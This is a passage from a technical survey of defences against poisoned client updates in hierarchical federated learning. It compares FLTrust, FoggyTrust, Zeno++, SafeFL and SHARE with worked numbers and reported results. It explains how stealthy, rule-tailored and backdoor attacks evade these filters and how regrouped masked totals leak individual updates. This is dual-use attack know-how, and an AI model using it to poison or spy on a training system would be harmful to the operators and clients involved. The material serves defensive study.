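All these comparisons need an honest majority among the updates compared, and an intermediate aggregator compares only those of its own group. Take 100 clients of which 20 are malicious. A single server that receives all 100 updates has four honest ones for every malicious one. Now divide the clients at random among ten aggregators, ten to each. The number of attackers $X$ in a given group follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, and the probability that honest clients are no longer a majority there is

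$$P(X \ge 5) = \sum_{k=5}^{10} \frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{80}{10-k}}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx 0.0215 + 0.0035 + 0.0004 \approx 0.025$$

(the terms for eight or more attackers are negligible). The probability is 2.5% for a single group, but the chance that at least one of the ten groups is in this position is about 24%.

Krum's condition is stricter. It allows at most three attackers among ten clients. A given group has four or more with a probability of 11%, so on average about one of the ten groups falls outside Krum's guarantee. A flat server with 100 clients could tolerate 48 attackers. Smaller groups fare worse. In a group of five, three attackers make a majority, which happens with a probability of 5.3%, so on average about one of the twenty groups has a majority of attackers.

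Assuming random placement is also optimistic. Clients report to a nearby aggregator, so an attacker who controls devices in one building or district can control many clients in the same group. If ten of the 20 attackers fill a group, its aggregator receives ten updates that agree with one another and detects nothing wrong. If nine attackers share a group with one honest client, the honest client's update is the outlier.

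### Allowing for too few attackers, or too many

The trimmed mean, Krum and Multi-Krum all require the number of attackers to protect against, which nobody knows. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) works out how much harm a wrong guess does. Let $f$ be the true number of attackers and $\hat f$ the guess.

If $\hat f$ is too low, the error can be arbitrarily large. Suppose J also sends (−21, −21) in the group of ten, and the aggregator trims only one value at each end. One value of −21 remains in each parameter, and the result is (−0.63, −0.88), which moves the model backwards. Trimming two values at each end gives (2, 1.83).

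If $\hat f$ is too high, the rule discards honest information. Chen and colleagues prove that the unavoidable squared error, measured against the variance of the honest updates, is at least

$$\frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}$$

and that a suitable rule can come within a constant factor of this. For ten clients with two attackers, the expression is 2/6 when the aggregator allows for two and 4/4 when it allows for four, three times as much.

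They also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 16 clients and the trimmed mean. The malicious clients sent random noise. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, where 10 is no better than guessing.

| Attackers allowed for | None present, strongly non-IID | None present, nearly IID | Four present, strongly non-IID | Four present, nearly IID |
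|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

Letting even one malicious update through was nearly as bad as having no defence. This was probably because the attack used such crude noise; an update with more modest values would do less damage if it got through. Excess caution lowered accuracy only slightly on nearly IID data, but by 22 percentage points on strongly non-IID data when there were no attackers.

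Choosing how many attackers to allow for is harder in a hierarchy because the true number differs from group to group. With the same 100 clients, the average group has two attackers. If every aggregator allows for two, about 32% of groups will have more than that. If every aggregator allows for four, the most it can allow for in a group of ten, only 2.5% of groups will have more, but the higher allowance has drawbacks for all the other groups, including the roughly 10% with no attacker.

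### Two filters designed for hierarchies

Screening can avoid relying on the local majority by comparing each client with something other than its neighbours. *Robust Hierarchical Federated Learning with Anomaly Detection in Cloud-Edge-End Cooperation Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes R-HFL, in which each edge server compares a client's new model with the server's own previous group model. The server keeps the client for that round if the cosine similarity exceeds a threshold $t$, then averages the models it has kept. All the edge servers do this in parallel, and the test takes very little computation.

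The simulation had five edge servers with five clients each. Each client had handwritten digits from only two classes. In every group round, each client sent a poisoned model with a probability of one half, so at least three of the five models were poisoned in half of all group rounds. The attacks added random noise to the parameters, reversed their signs, or added noise to the training data. Without attacks, the hierarchical system reached 88.7% accuracy.

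| Threshold $t$ | Noise in parameters | Signs reversed | Noise in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 40.6 | 1.2 | 84.7 |
| 0 | 41.1 | 86.4 | 84.7 |
| 0.5 | 86.4 | 86.4 | 84.7 |
| 0.65 | – | – | 82.7 |
| 0.8 | – | – | 86.6 |
| 0.95 | 86.3 | 86.2 | 86.4 |
| 1 | 20.6 | 20.6 | 20.6 |

Against the two attacks on the parameters, a threshold of 0.5 recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, and the filter classified almost every model correctly. No rule that relies on a majority within the group could have done this. The filter did less well against data poisoning. At 0.5 it accepted every model, and at 0.65 the result was worse than with no filter, even though it classified 83% of the models correctly. Zhou and colleagues explain that the remaining poisoned models and the loss of honest participants together outweighed the benefit of filtering.

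R-HFL's weakness is that it compares whole models. A client starts from the group model and changes it somewhat, so the new model points in nearly the same direction as the old one whatever the client did. A change shorter than 87% of the model's own length cannot bring the cosine similarity below 0.5, and one shorter than 31% cannot bring it below 0.95. An attacker who keeps the change that short passes, whatever its direction. The attacks in the simulation were far larger. Because R-HFL compares each new model with the group's last one, a successful attack also shifts the standard for the next round.

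Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust hierarchical federated learning with dual-layer filtering mechanism*, argue that a single measure, such as distance or density, misses malicious updates that deviate only slightly. Their method, DF-HFL, first estimates how each device's data are distributed, using kernel density estimation, which builds a smooth curve from scattered values. It then clusters devices to minimize the differences within each cluster. It computes a density weight for each cluster and a local weight for each device, compares local with global weights, and filters out those whose difference crosses a threshold. A final averaging filter reduces the effect of any malicious updates that remain. Because it clusters devices first, the method can compare a device that has unusual data with others like it, which would help H if the group contained another client like it.

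In tests on two image collections, a heart-disease dataset and a bank-marketing dataset, accuracy was 5.18% better than with plain averaging, 6.44% better than with Multi-Krum and 38.98% better than with Krum. By these figures, both Krum and Multi-Krum did worse than averaging with no defence, Krum by a wide margin. This is probably because Krum reduces a whole group to one client's update, which is a poor substitute for the average when clients' data differ.

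### Honest clients who look malicious

González and colleagues note that robust rules discard some honest updates as outliers when data are highly non-IID. Zhou and colleagues work out how this affects the model in R-HFL. If the filter drops client $i$ with probability $p_i$, the system minimises a weighted version of the average error over all clients, in which client $i$'s weight is multiplied by $1-p_i$. If a hospital with rare cases has its update rejected in nine rounds out of ten, it has a tenth of the influence on the model that it would have without the filter.

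Distance can fail to separate malicious updates from unusual honest ones. In *PRODIGY*, Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025) trained ten clients on strongly non-IID images, with three clients sending the reverse of their true gradients, and measured all the pairwise distances in one round. One malicious update was closer to an honest client's update than a second honest client's update was, so no threshold on distance from the first client could have kept the second honest update and dropped the malicious one.

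A common remedy is to reduce the differences between updates before screening. Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest updates, itself included, and passes these averages to the median, Krum or another rule. Bucketing averages random subsets instead. Another approach is to correct mistakes after screening. *FedDLAD* (Ding et al., 2025) describes a defence for non-hierarchical systems with a "Pardon" module, which readmits honest clients that an earlier stage had placed in the untrusted group.

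### Attackers who stay within the honest spread

An attacker can hide malicious updates within the same variation. Yin and colleagues noted in 2018 that malicious messages with moderate values are hard to detect and can still do significant harm. An attack known as "A Little Is Enough" exploits this by having the malicious clients estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates for every parameter, then all send the mean shifted by a small multiple of the standard deviation.

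Suppose seven honest clients send 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 for some parameter. Their mean is 4 and their standard deviation is 2. Three attackers each send 2, one standard deviation below the mean. Four of the honest values are at least that far from the mean, so the attackers don't stand out. The median of all ten values is 2.5, and the trimmed mean with three removed at each end is 2.75. Krum returns 2, because the attackers are one another's nearest neighbours and have the lowest scores. The plain average is 3.4, which is closer to the honest mean than the result of any of the three defences.

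Ergisi and colleagues found this pattern in full training runs. Their group of ten clients, three of them malicious, was a plausible size for a single edge server. The clients had strongly non-IID CIFAR-10 images, took ten local steps per round and sent running averages of their updates, which are steadier than single updates. Ergisi and colleagues applied nearest-neighbour mixing before the median, trimmed mean and Krum. The table gives the final accuracy in per cent for three attacks: the honest average reversed and greatly enlarged, the small shift just described, and each attacker's own gradient reversed.

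| Rule | No attack | Enlarged reversed average | Small shift | Own gradient reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 69.9 | 10.0 | 23.6 | 64.0 |
| Median | 76.9 | 67.2 | 15.9 | 58.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 77.0 | 68.3 | 11.3 | 59.2 |
| Krum | 70.1 | 63.0 | 18.8 | 39.6 |
| PRODIGY | 66.2 | 66.1 | 57.2 | 46.7 |

The standard rules worked well against the crude attack, which reduced the model to random guessing under plain averaging. Against the small shift, they did worse than no defence. On IID data, with everything else the same, they kept about 80% accuracy under the small shift, so their failure required both the attack and the spread of honest updates.

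Ergisi and colleagues propose PRODIGY, a rule that treats excessive agreement between updates as suspicious. It gives each client one score for closeness to the group and another for the variety among its nearest neighbours, and multiplies the two. Attackers who send identical updates have no variety around them and get a weight of zero. In the example with seven honest clients, this removes all three attackers, along with the honest client who happened to send 2. PRODIGY had the lowest accuracy in the table when there was no attack, and it was clearly less accurate than plain averaging when attackers reversed their own gradients. Attackers could also vary their updates slightly to avoid looking alike, and Ergisi and colleagues leave the best attacks against such a defence to later work.

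*EIFL* (2026) describes the older rules Krum, the median and Bulyan as somewhat helpful but not effective enough. Bulyan selects updates with Krum and then applies a kind of trimmed mean. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks that adversaries optimise against particular aggregation rules, so attackers can use a published rule to work out what their updates have to pass.

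An attacker who shifts the model slightly in every round may still be detectable over many rounds. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Fire Detection with a Rotating Coordinator*, Argyrou, Bahroun and colleagues (2026) trained a fire detector for indoor cameras with a rule that considers each client's history. They report that the rule removes stealthy attackers that single-round filters miss. An edge server with a stable set of clients is well suited to keeping such a history. *EnCAgg* considers an obvious countermeasure, in which malicious clients send honest updates in some rounds to earn trust and poisoned ones in others. The number of active attackers then changes from round to round, and so does the right value of $\hat f$.

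## Testing updates against data the aggregator holds

Comparing clients' updates fails when attackers are the majority in a group, and it works poorly when malicious updates stay within the spread of honest ones. An intermediate aggregator relies less on these comparisons if it holds a reference dataset, a small set of examples that its operators know to be clean. It can train on these examples to estimate which way an honest update should point, or use them to measure how well each client's model predicts, but both tests need unmasked updates.

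### How FLTrust scores an update

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, describe a rule for a single server, which an intermediate aggregator can apply unchanged to its own group. In each round, the aggregator trains the current model on its reference dataset with the same settings as the clients, which gives it an update of its own, $g_0$. It then computes the cosine similarity $c_i$ between $g_0$ and each client's update $g_i$. This is the client's trust score, except that negative values become zero. Next, the aggregator stretches or shrinks every update to the length of $g_0$, so that no client gains influence by sending a long one. The result is the average of the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score:

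$$g = \frac{\sum_i \max(0, c_i)\,\dfrac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\, g_i}{\sum_i \max(0, c_i)}$$

Suppose that the aggregator's own update is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, and that three clients report to it.

| Client | Update | Length | Cosine similarity | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (2, 1.5) | 2.5 | 0.96 | 0.96 | (4, 3) |
| Reversed | (−3, −4) | 5 | −1 | 0 | (−3, −4) |
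| Oversized | (50, 0) | 50 | 0.6 | 0.6 | (5, 0) |

The weighted average is (0.96 × (4, 3) + 0.6 × (5, 0)) / 1.56, or about (4.4, 1.8). The plain average of the updates as sent is (16.3, −0.8), which is far too long and moves the second parameter in the wrong direction.

The reversed update has no effect on the result, but the oversized one keeps 38% of the weight because its direction is only 53 degrees from the aggregator's. Any update within 90 degrees gets some weight, and only a score of zero marks a client as suspect, so FLTrust is better at limiting harm than at identifying attackers. The weights also don't depend on how many examples a client reports, so a client gains nothing by exaggerating that number.

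Keeping the negative scores can make the result too large. A negative weight turns a reversed update round again, but a negative score also reduces the denominator. In the example, the scores would add up to 0.56 instead of 1.56, and the result would be (17.6, 12.3), more than four times as long as the aggregator's own update. When Cao and colleagues kept the negative scores, a classifier of handwritten digits had an error rate of 28% without any attack and at least 90% under every attack they tried. With the full rule, its error rate was 5% or 6%.

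The aggregator uses its own update to guide the average but does not include it. In the same digit test, a model trained only on the 100 reference examples had a 21% error rate, so the examples are too few to train a good model, though they still give a usable direction. Including the aggregator's update in the average with a trust score of 1 raised the error rate to 94% under an attack designed for FLTrust.

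### Screening without an honest majority

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets, most of them images, with 20% of the clients malicious. In their strongest attacks, the malicious clients know every honest update and the aggregation rule, and calculate which updates will push the result furthest in the wrong direction. The Krum attack is tailored to Krum, the Trim attack is tailored to the trimmed mean and the median, and an adaptive attack is tailored to FLTrust. On CIFAR-10, the Trim attack raised the trimmed mean's error from 24% to 72%, but raised FLTrust's error only from 18% to 20%. FLTrust's error was also 20% under the adaptive attack.

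FLTrust does not need an honest majority, which is an advantage for an intermediate aggregator with a small group. On handwritten digits, it withstood the existing attacks with up to 90% of clients malicious. It withstood the adaptive attack with roughly 40–60% malicious, depending on the dataset. However, the tests used 100 clients on most datasets, so ten honest clients remained even when 90% were malicious. A group of ten with the same share malicious would have only one honest client.

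The accompanying proof bounds the error for any number of malicious clients, but it assumes that the reference data and every client's data come from the same distribution. It also assumes that clients take one training step per round, as they did in all the experiments, whereas clients in a hierarchy usually take several. An aggregator that takes as many steps on 100 examples may start to overfit them, which would make its update a worse reference for testing the clients' updates.

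### When the reference data do not match the clients

Cao and colleagues also tested unbalanced reference datasets, drawing a growing share of the data from a single class. The table gives the error rate on CIFAR-10 in per cent, where random guessing would give 90.

| Share of reference data from one class | No attack | Trim attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 18 | 20 | 20 |
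| 40% | 18 | 24 | 27 |
| 60% | 21 | 63 | 68 |
| 80% | 90 | 90 | 90 |

A moderate imbalance does little harm. At 60%, though, the model looks almost normal until somebody attacks it, so an operator who tested the system only with honest clients would probably miss the problem.

A single reference dataset for a whole network can have the same effect even if it is perfectly balanced, because each client's data may not be. Suppose an honest client with unusual data sends (4, −3) in the example above. This update is at right angles to the aggregator's (3, 4), so the client's trust score is zero. If its data stay unusual, it will score near zero in every round, and the model will learn almost nothing from it. Meanwhile, an attacker whose update is closer to the reference direction keeps its influence.

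A reference dataset at the top would also let the top server score only whole groups, not clients.

### FoggyTrust

*FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) gives each intermediate aggregator its own reference dataset. Each aggregator runs FLTrust on its own clients' updates and passes the result to the top server, which combines the groups' results without trust scores. The idea is that people in one place often have similar data even when the whole population does not. In the paper's example, phone keyboard users in Wisconsin may write much like one another but differently from users in Alabama.

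In Rassou and Gonzalez's main tests, 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, trained on images in ten classes. Half of each client's images came from one dominant class and the rest were spread evenly over the other nine. Rassou and Gonzalez grouped the clients by dominant class under ten aggregators, with ten clients each. They drew 100 reference images for each aggregator, with the same bias towards its clients' dominant class.

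The top server either took a plain average of the groups' results or used a method designed for groups with different data. One such method, SCAFFOLD, adds correction terms to keep training from drifting as much towards local data. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. In label flipping, malicious clients train on wrong labels, and in the Scaling attack they plant a backdoor and enlarge their updates.

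| Attack | FLTrust | FoggyTrust, plain average at the top | FoggyTrust, SCAFFOLD at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 54.0 | 55.0 |
| Label flipping | 52.8 | 50.0 | 51.4 |
| Krum | 32.1 | 48.4 | 49.2 |
| Trim | 32.6 | 51.7 | 52.3 |
| Scaling | 50.4 | 52.1 | 55.6 |

FoggyTrust's gains of 16 to 20 percentage points over FLTrust under the Krum and Trim attacks are the best evidence for local reference data, but the FLTrust baseline is weak. Cao and colleagues reported about 80% accuracy for FLTrust on CIFAR-10 under the same attacks. Rassou and Gonzalez could not reach that accuracy even without an attack, and they suspect the original work used an undisclosed starting model or processing step. It is unclear how much of FoggyTrust's lead would remain over a better-trained FLTrust.

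FoggyTrust and FLTrust performed similarly on easier images. On handwritten digits, FoggyTrust was ahead by about three points under the Trim attack and slightly behind under the Krum attack and label flipping. On clothing images, FLTrust was ahead under the Trim attack, and plain averaging beat both methods under label flipping.

Rassou and Gonzalez attribute the weakness against label flipping partly to the small groups. Clients that train on flipped labels send plausible updates that agree with one another, and an aggregator with ten clients has fewer honest updates to outweigh them than a server with 100. The paper does not report how the attackers were distributed across the groups, which would matter here.

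FoggyTrust also used 1,000 trusted images, ten times as many as FLTrust. When Rassou and Gonzalez divided only 100 images among the ten aggregators, accuracy on handwritten digits without an attack fell from 96.27% to 78.82%. An operator therefore has to collect a full reference dataset for every aggregator, so a network with a thousand base stations would need 100,000 labelled examples.

Rassou and Gonzalez built the groups in these tests to be homogeneous, which suited the method, but real aggregators serve whichever clients are nearby. Liu and colleagues studied groups that each had one client for every digit. All such groups have the same overall mix of digits, so a local reference dataset would fit individual clients no better than a global one.

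Rassou and Gonzalez ran one test with natural groups, using photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in three places: the Karoo semi-desert and Kruger savanna in South Africa, and the Serengeti grassland in Tanzania. Each place had one aggregator and ten clients, and six of the 30 clients were malicious. Under the Trim attack, FLTrust's accuracy fell from 63.83% to 42.97%, while FoggyTrust's fell only from 64.55% to 60.29%. Yet plain averaging did best with no attack, under label flipping and under the Trim attack.

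Rassou and Gonzalez call this counter-intuitive, and suggest that weather, light and camera position make data vary widely even within one place. Another likely reason is that the Trim attack is not tailored to plain averaging. Training also lasted only 200 rounds, compared with 1,500 or more in the other tests. Because the undefended system performed best even under attack, this experiment is a poor test of the defences. The wildlife results support local reference data over a single global set, but they give an operator no reason to prefer either to plain averaging.

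### Scoring updates by their loss

Instead of comparing directions, an aggregator can check whether an update improves predictions on trusted data. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, score a client's gradient $g$ by how much it would lower the model's loss, a measure of its error, minus a penalty for size:

$$\text{score}(g) = f_s(x) - f_s(x - \gamma g) - \rho \lVert g \rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is the current model, $f_s$ is the loss on a sample of trusted data, $\gamma$ is the step size and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. The server accepts the gradient if its score is at least $-\gamma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. Xie and colleagues designed the test for servers that apply each update as soon as it arrives and so have no others to compare it with. Because the test needs only one update at a time, it also works on a group total.

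Computing the loss again for every update is expensive. Zeno++ therefore rescales $g$ to the length of $v$, the gradient on the trusted data, and estimates the fall in loss from the two gradients. Dividing the resulting condition by $\gamma\lVert v\rVert^2$ turns it into

$$\cos(v, g) \ge \frac{\rho}{\gamma} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

This test applies a threshold to FLTrust's similarity measure instead of using it as a graded weight. With no tolerance and $\rho/\gamma = 0.5$, Zeno++ would accept both the honest and the oversized update from the earlier example, while at 0.7 it would accept only the honest one. A positive tolerance makes the test more lenient late in training, when $v$ becomes short.

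In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025), the server computes the loss of every client's model on trusted data, divides the losses into a low and a high cluster, and averages only the models in the low one. This avoids having to choose a loss threshold. The experiments used ten clients, five of them malicious; ten is a realistic number for one edge server. Under label flipping on handwritten digits, the method kept 98.4% accuracy, while Multi-Krum fell to 49.8%. Multi-Krum did about as well under the other two attacks, sign reversal and random noise, but it had to be given the number of attackers.

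These tests used IID data, where honest losses are nearly equal. With non-IID data, forcing a division into two clusters could exclude an honest client even when nobody is attacking, as k-means can when it clusters the updates themselves. The server also had far more trusted data than in FLTrust. Kritharakis and colleagues took it from the standard test sets, which left 4,000 to 5,000 images for scoring.

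In *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, Raza, Li and colleagues (2022) object to judging clients by accuracy alone, because an honest client with little data may send a weak model and an attacker can train on the test examples to score well. Their server instead trains a reference model on public data and records the activity in its last hidden layer for each input. It then trains a second model, the auditor, to recognise this activity as normal. When a client's model arrives, the server runs test inputs through it and counts how often the auditor classifies the resulting activity as abnormal.

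In tests on heart recordings and movement data, the auditor classed 10–24% of honest clients' activity as abnormal, compared with 48–100% for malicious clients. The cut-offs were 25% and 30%. The gap is wide, but the tests used only three clients, one of them malicious. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that a small amount of poison would stay below the cut-off and that several attackers could combine their small amounts.

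### Who could supply the data

For some tasks, an operator can make a reference dataset. Cao and colleagues mention that Google had employees type on its Gboard keyboard to create one, and that a company could pay people to label a hundred digits. Xie and colleagues suggest getting the data from a trusted third party, or from trusted clients that upload some of their data with added noise to protect privacy. Kritharakis and colleagues point out that a trusted client could act as the server and use its own data. In a hierarchy, a hospital that serves as the aggregator for its clinics could use its own patient data, provided that its patients resemble the clinics' patients.

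Raza and colleagues rely on public datasets, which exist in many fields and that a research community can check and correct. They warn that this works only while the classes stay stable. A public dataset would be a poor guide for a rapidly changing virus or computer intrusions, where attackers keep changing their methods.

Attackers can target whoever supplies the reference data. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if an insider poisons the reference dataset or if the examples come from the internet. If every aggregator has its own dataset, a poisoned one harms only that aggregator's group, but an attacker has more datasets to target.

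### Synthetic reference data

Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, try to avoid using any real data. In their method, SafeFL, the server saves the global models from the first 25 or 30 rounds and creates 100 artificial examples. It trains a saved model on these examples for 15 steps, measures how far the result is from the model saved 15 rounds later, and adjusts the examples to shrink the gap. After thousands of repetitions, the examples have roughly the same effect on the model as the clients' real data, though they need not look like it.

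From then on, the server computes every client's loss on these examples. One variant keeps the clients whose loss is at or below the median. A second variant clusters the clients by loss and keeps the largest cluster. In tests with 30% of the clients malicious, the clustering variant classified 95–100% of clients correctly on CIFAR-10 under six attacks, compared with 70–88% for FLTrust.

These detection figures should be treated with caution. The median variant rejects half of the clients in every round, as Dou and colleagues say. With no attackers, it should classify only about 50% of clients correctly, but the paper reports 92–99%. With 30 attackers among 100 clients, its accuracy could not exceed 80%, but the paper reports about 90% or more in nearly every case. The labels for the false-alarm and missed-detection rates also appear to be swapped. With 30% of clients malicious, one competing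 method has a reported false-alarm rate of 100% but an accuracy of 70%, which is possible only if it flagged no clients at all.

SafeFL also brings back the need for an honest majority. During the first rounds, the server has no artificial examples, so it clusters the clients' models and averages the largest cluster. If attackers control that cluster, they influence the examples the server later uses to judge every client.

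An intermediate aggregator could run SafeFL on its own group's models, but its group may lack that majority. The top server could instead build one dataset from the global models and send it to every aggregator. That dataset would reflect the whole network, so it would fit unusual groups poorly, as FLTrust's single reference dataset does. Dou and colleagues tested neither arrangement; their systems had a single server and at least 60 clients.

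### Backdoors that clean data miss

A clean reference dataset contains no inputs with the attacker's trigger, so a backdoored model can have a low loss on it. In one test by Cao and colleagues that used plain averaging, the Scaling attack made the digit classifier give the attacker's chosen answer for every image with the trigger. The classifier's error on clean images was 2%, compared with 4% without the attack. They suspect that the attackers' extra training images helped the model generalise.

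Comparing directions can also miss a backdoor. Suppose a malicious update has a useful part of length 1, in the same direction as the aggregator's own update, and a backdoor part of length 0.5 at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between the two updates is $1/\sqrt{1.25}$, or about 0.89, so FLTrust gives the client nearly full weight. An honest client with unusual data could easily score lower.

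FLTrust limits backdoors that depend on oversized updates, because it rescales them. Cao and colleagues found that with 20% of clients malicious, the Scaling attack succeeded on at most 3% of trigger images across their six datasets. Dou and colleagues tested FLTrust on CIFAR-10 with 30% of clients malicious, and the same kind of attack succeeded on 45% of trigger images.

They also tried an attack that divides the trigger among several malicious clients. On STL-10, another image dataset, it succeeded 70% of the time against FLTrust, while accuracy on clean images was 49%, compared with 50% without an attack. Against SafeFL's clustering variant, the same attack succeeded 4% of the time. This is encouraging, but the defense depends on backdoored models having a visibly higher loss on artificial examples that contain no trigger. An attacker who knew the method could train to keep that loss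 low.

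## Screening when only group totals are visible

Most of the tests described so far require the aggregator to read each client's update, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. Cryptographic protocols can compute more than sums on hidden values, but medians, rankings and distances need far more computation or communication than additions. Most designs therefore reveal something besides the final sum, and they differ in what they reveal and to whom.

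### Random groups and a robust rule

One compromise is to mask updates only within small groups and then compare the groups. Velicheti, Xia and Koyejo (2021), in *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering*, call their version SHARE. It has a single server, but an intermediate aggregator with enough clients could take the server's place. A round has four steps:

1. The aggregator divides its clients at random into groups of equal size.
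2. The clients in each group mask their updates against one another, so the aggregator learns only the group's average.
3. The aggregator applies a robust rule, such as the trimmed mean or Krum, to the group averages as if each were one client's update.
4. The aggregator shuffles the clients into new groups, and they send the same updates again under new masks. After $R$ groupings, it averages the $R$ results and applies that average to the model.

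Regrouping costs bandwidth, because each client uploads its whole update once per grouping.

The top server could also treat each intermediate aggregator's clients as one of SHARE's groups and compare the totals it receives. But location determines each client's aggregator, so these groups are not random and the server cannot reshuffle them.

### Why larger groups tolerate fewer attackers

A malicious client can send any values, so it can move its group's average anywhere. The robust rule then has to treat the whole group as bad. Suppose the rule withstands bad inputs up to a share $\alpha$ of the total. With $n$ separate updates, it withstands $q_0 = \alpha n$ attackers. With groups of $m$, it receives only $n/m$ averages and withstands $\alpha n/m = q_0/m$ contaminated groups. In the worst case, every attacker is in a different group, so the system withstands only

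$$q = \frac{q_0}{m}$$

attackers. Random placement usually puts some attackers together, which leaves more groups clean. In their main test, Velicheti and colleagues had 60 clients, 12 of them malicious. The probability that a random group of three contains no attacker is

$$\frac{48}{60}\cdot\frac{47}{59}\cdot\frac{46}{58} \approx 0.51$$

The table extends the calculation to other group sizes. The median withstands contaminated groups as long as they are fewer than half.

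| Group size | Number of groups | Chance that a group is clean | Clean groups expected | Attackers the median withstands in the worst case | Honest clients grouped with an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 80% | 48 | 29 | 0% |
| 2 | 30 | 64% | 19.1 | 14 | 20% |
| 3 | 20 | 51% | 10.1 | 9 | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 25% | 2.5 | 4 | 69% |
| 10 | 6 | 9% | 0.5 | 2 | 89% |

These numbers are discouraging for an intermediate aggregator with few clients. With ten clients, it could form three groups of three or four, and two attackers in different groups would contaminate most of the groups.

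The last column shows why SHARE regroups clients. If the rule drops every contaminated group, a single grouping into threes excludes 37% of honest clients. Over three independent groupings, only 5% are excluded every time, and over ten, about one in 20,000. With groups of six, 2.6% would still be excluded all ten times.

Grouping can also help when clients' data differ, because random grouping evens out some of the differences between honest clients, much as bucketing does. In a test without attackers, where each client had images from only two classes, the median and Krum failed on individual clients' updates but did better within SHARE, especially with more groupings.

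### Twelve attackers among 60 clients

The main test spread CIFAR-10 images evenly over the clients, and the malicious clients trained on flipped labels. Training diverged without a defence. It converged under both the trimmed mean and Krum when groups had three clients, but as the groups got larger, accuracy fell and training began to diverge.

Velicheti and colleagues explain this with the formula $q_0/m$. Their trimmed mean removed two thirds of its inputs, which would be 40 out of 60 separate updates. They take $q_0$ to be 40, so groups of three should withstand 40/3, or about 13 attackers, which is more than the 12 in the test.

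This count is too high. A trimmed mean that removes 40 values normally takes 20 from each end, so if all the attackers send values at the same end, the 21st gets through. The usual worst-case limit is therefore 20. A limit of 40 would also mean that the rule withstood a two-thirds majority of attackers. With $q_0=20$, groups of three withstand only six attackers, half the number in the test.

Even with random placement, about ten of the 20 groups were contaminated on average, while the rule removed only six or seven averages at each end. The training runs therefore succeeded without a guarantee, probably because flipping labels is a mild attack. About 40% of the groups of three had one attacker and only 10% had two or three, so honest clients were the majority in nine groups out of ten and kept those groups' averages roughly correct.

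The failure with larger groups fits this explanation too. As groups grow, their averages get closer to the average of all 60 clients, and plain averaging failed in this test. Both values of $q_0$ put 12 attackers beyond the limit for groups of six, so the failure doesn't show which value is right. A coordinated attack by seven to 13 clients, with groups of three, would be a useful test. Velicheti and colleagues tried a stronger attack, in which the malicious clients sent the reverse of their own average update, enlarged tenfold in some runs, but they used only three attackers against the trimmed mean and Krum. An operator should therefore plan for the lower limit.

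### Adding a reference dataset

SHARE did better when the server tested each group's average with Zeno++, which scores an update against trusted data. The trusted dataset contained 2,500 images, or 5% of the training data, balanced across the ten classes. Under label flipping, training reached the accuracy of an attack-free run at every group size tested. Zeno++ needs some clean groups, but not a majority. When attackers were numerous or groups were large, additional groupings raised accuracy because they gave the server more chances to find a clean group.

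*ClusterGuard* (Zhao, Wan and Guan) also combines masked groups with a reference dataset. As in FLTrust, the server computes its own update from that dataset, but it drops any group whose average differs too much from this update in size or direction. If every group fails the test, the server skips the round. With 20% of clients malicious, the model stayed about as accurate as one trained without an attack.

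ClusterGuard assumes that there are fewer attackers than groups, so at least one group has no attackers. If 20% of clients are malicious, this requires groups of at most four. ClusterGuard also stops the server from choosing the groups, because a dishonest server could place one honest client among colluding ones, who could subtract their own updates from the group's total to obtain the honest client's update. Instead, each client derives a random number from its secret key and the round number, which other clients can verify, and the combined numbers determine the groups.

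### What regrouping reveals

Regrouping weakens the masks' protection. Suppose clients A, B, C and D send the values 5, 8, 3 and 6, and the aggregator sees only totals for pairs.

| Grouping | First total | Second total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A + B = 13 | C + D = 9 |
| 2 | A + C = 8 | B + D = 14 |
| 3 | A + D = 11 | B + C = 11 |

Adding A + B to A + C and subtracting B + C leaves twice A's value, so A sent (13 + 8 − 11) / 2 = 5. The other three values follow by subtraction. No single grouping reveals any client's value, and secure aggregation ran correctly for each total. The calculation works because the clients send the same updates in every grouping.

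With 60 clients in groups of three, each grouping gives the aggregator 20 equations. Recovering every update takes at least four groupings, although Velicheti and colleagues put the minimum at $m$, which is three here. The totals in every grouping add up to the same grand total, so each grouping after the first adds at most 19 new equations. Three groupings therefore give at most 58 equations for 60 unknown updates, and four give up to 77.

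SHARE's experiments used ten groupings by default. If the groups are random, a curious server that keeps the totals could almost certainly solve for all 60 updates despite the masks. Velicheti and colleagues acknowledge that this risk approaches certainty as the number of groupings grows, and they often got good results from a single grouping. An aggregator that wants both screening and privacy should therefore group its clients only once per training round. Because updates change between rounds, subtracting totals from different rounds doesn't recover individual updates exactly, although the totals may still leak information over many rounds.

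Members of a small group may also be able to work out another member's update. In a group of three, two clients who know the total can subtract their own updates to obtain the third.

### Hidden groups and high-order digits

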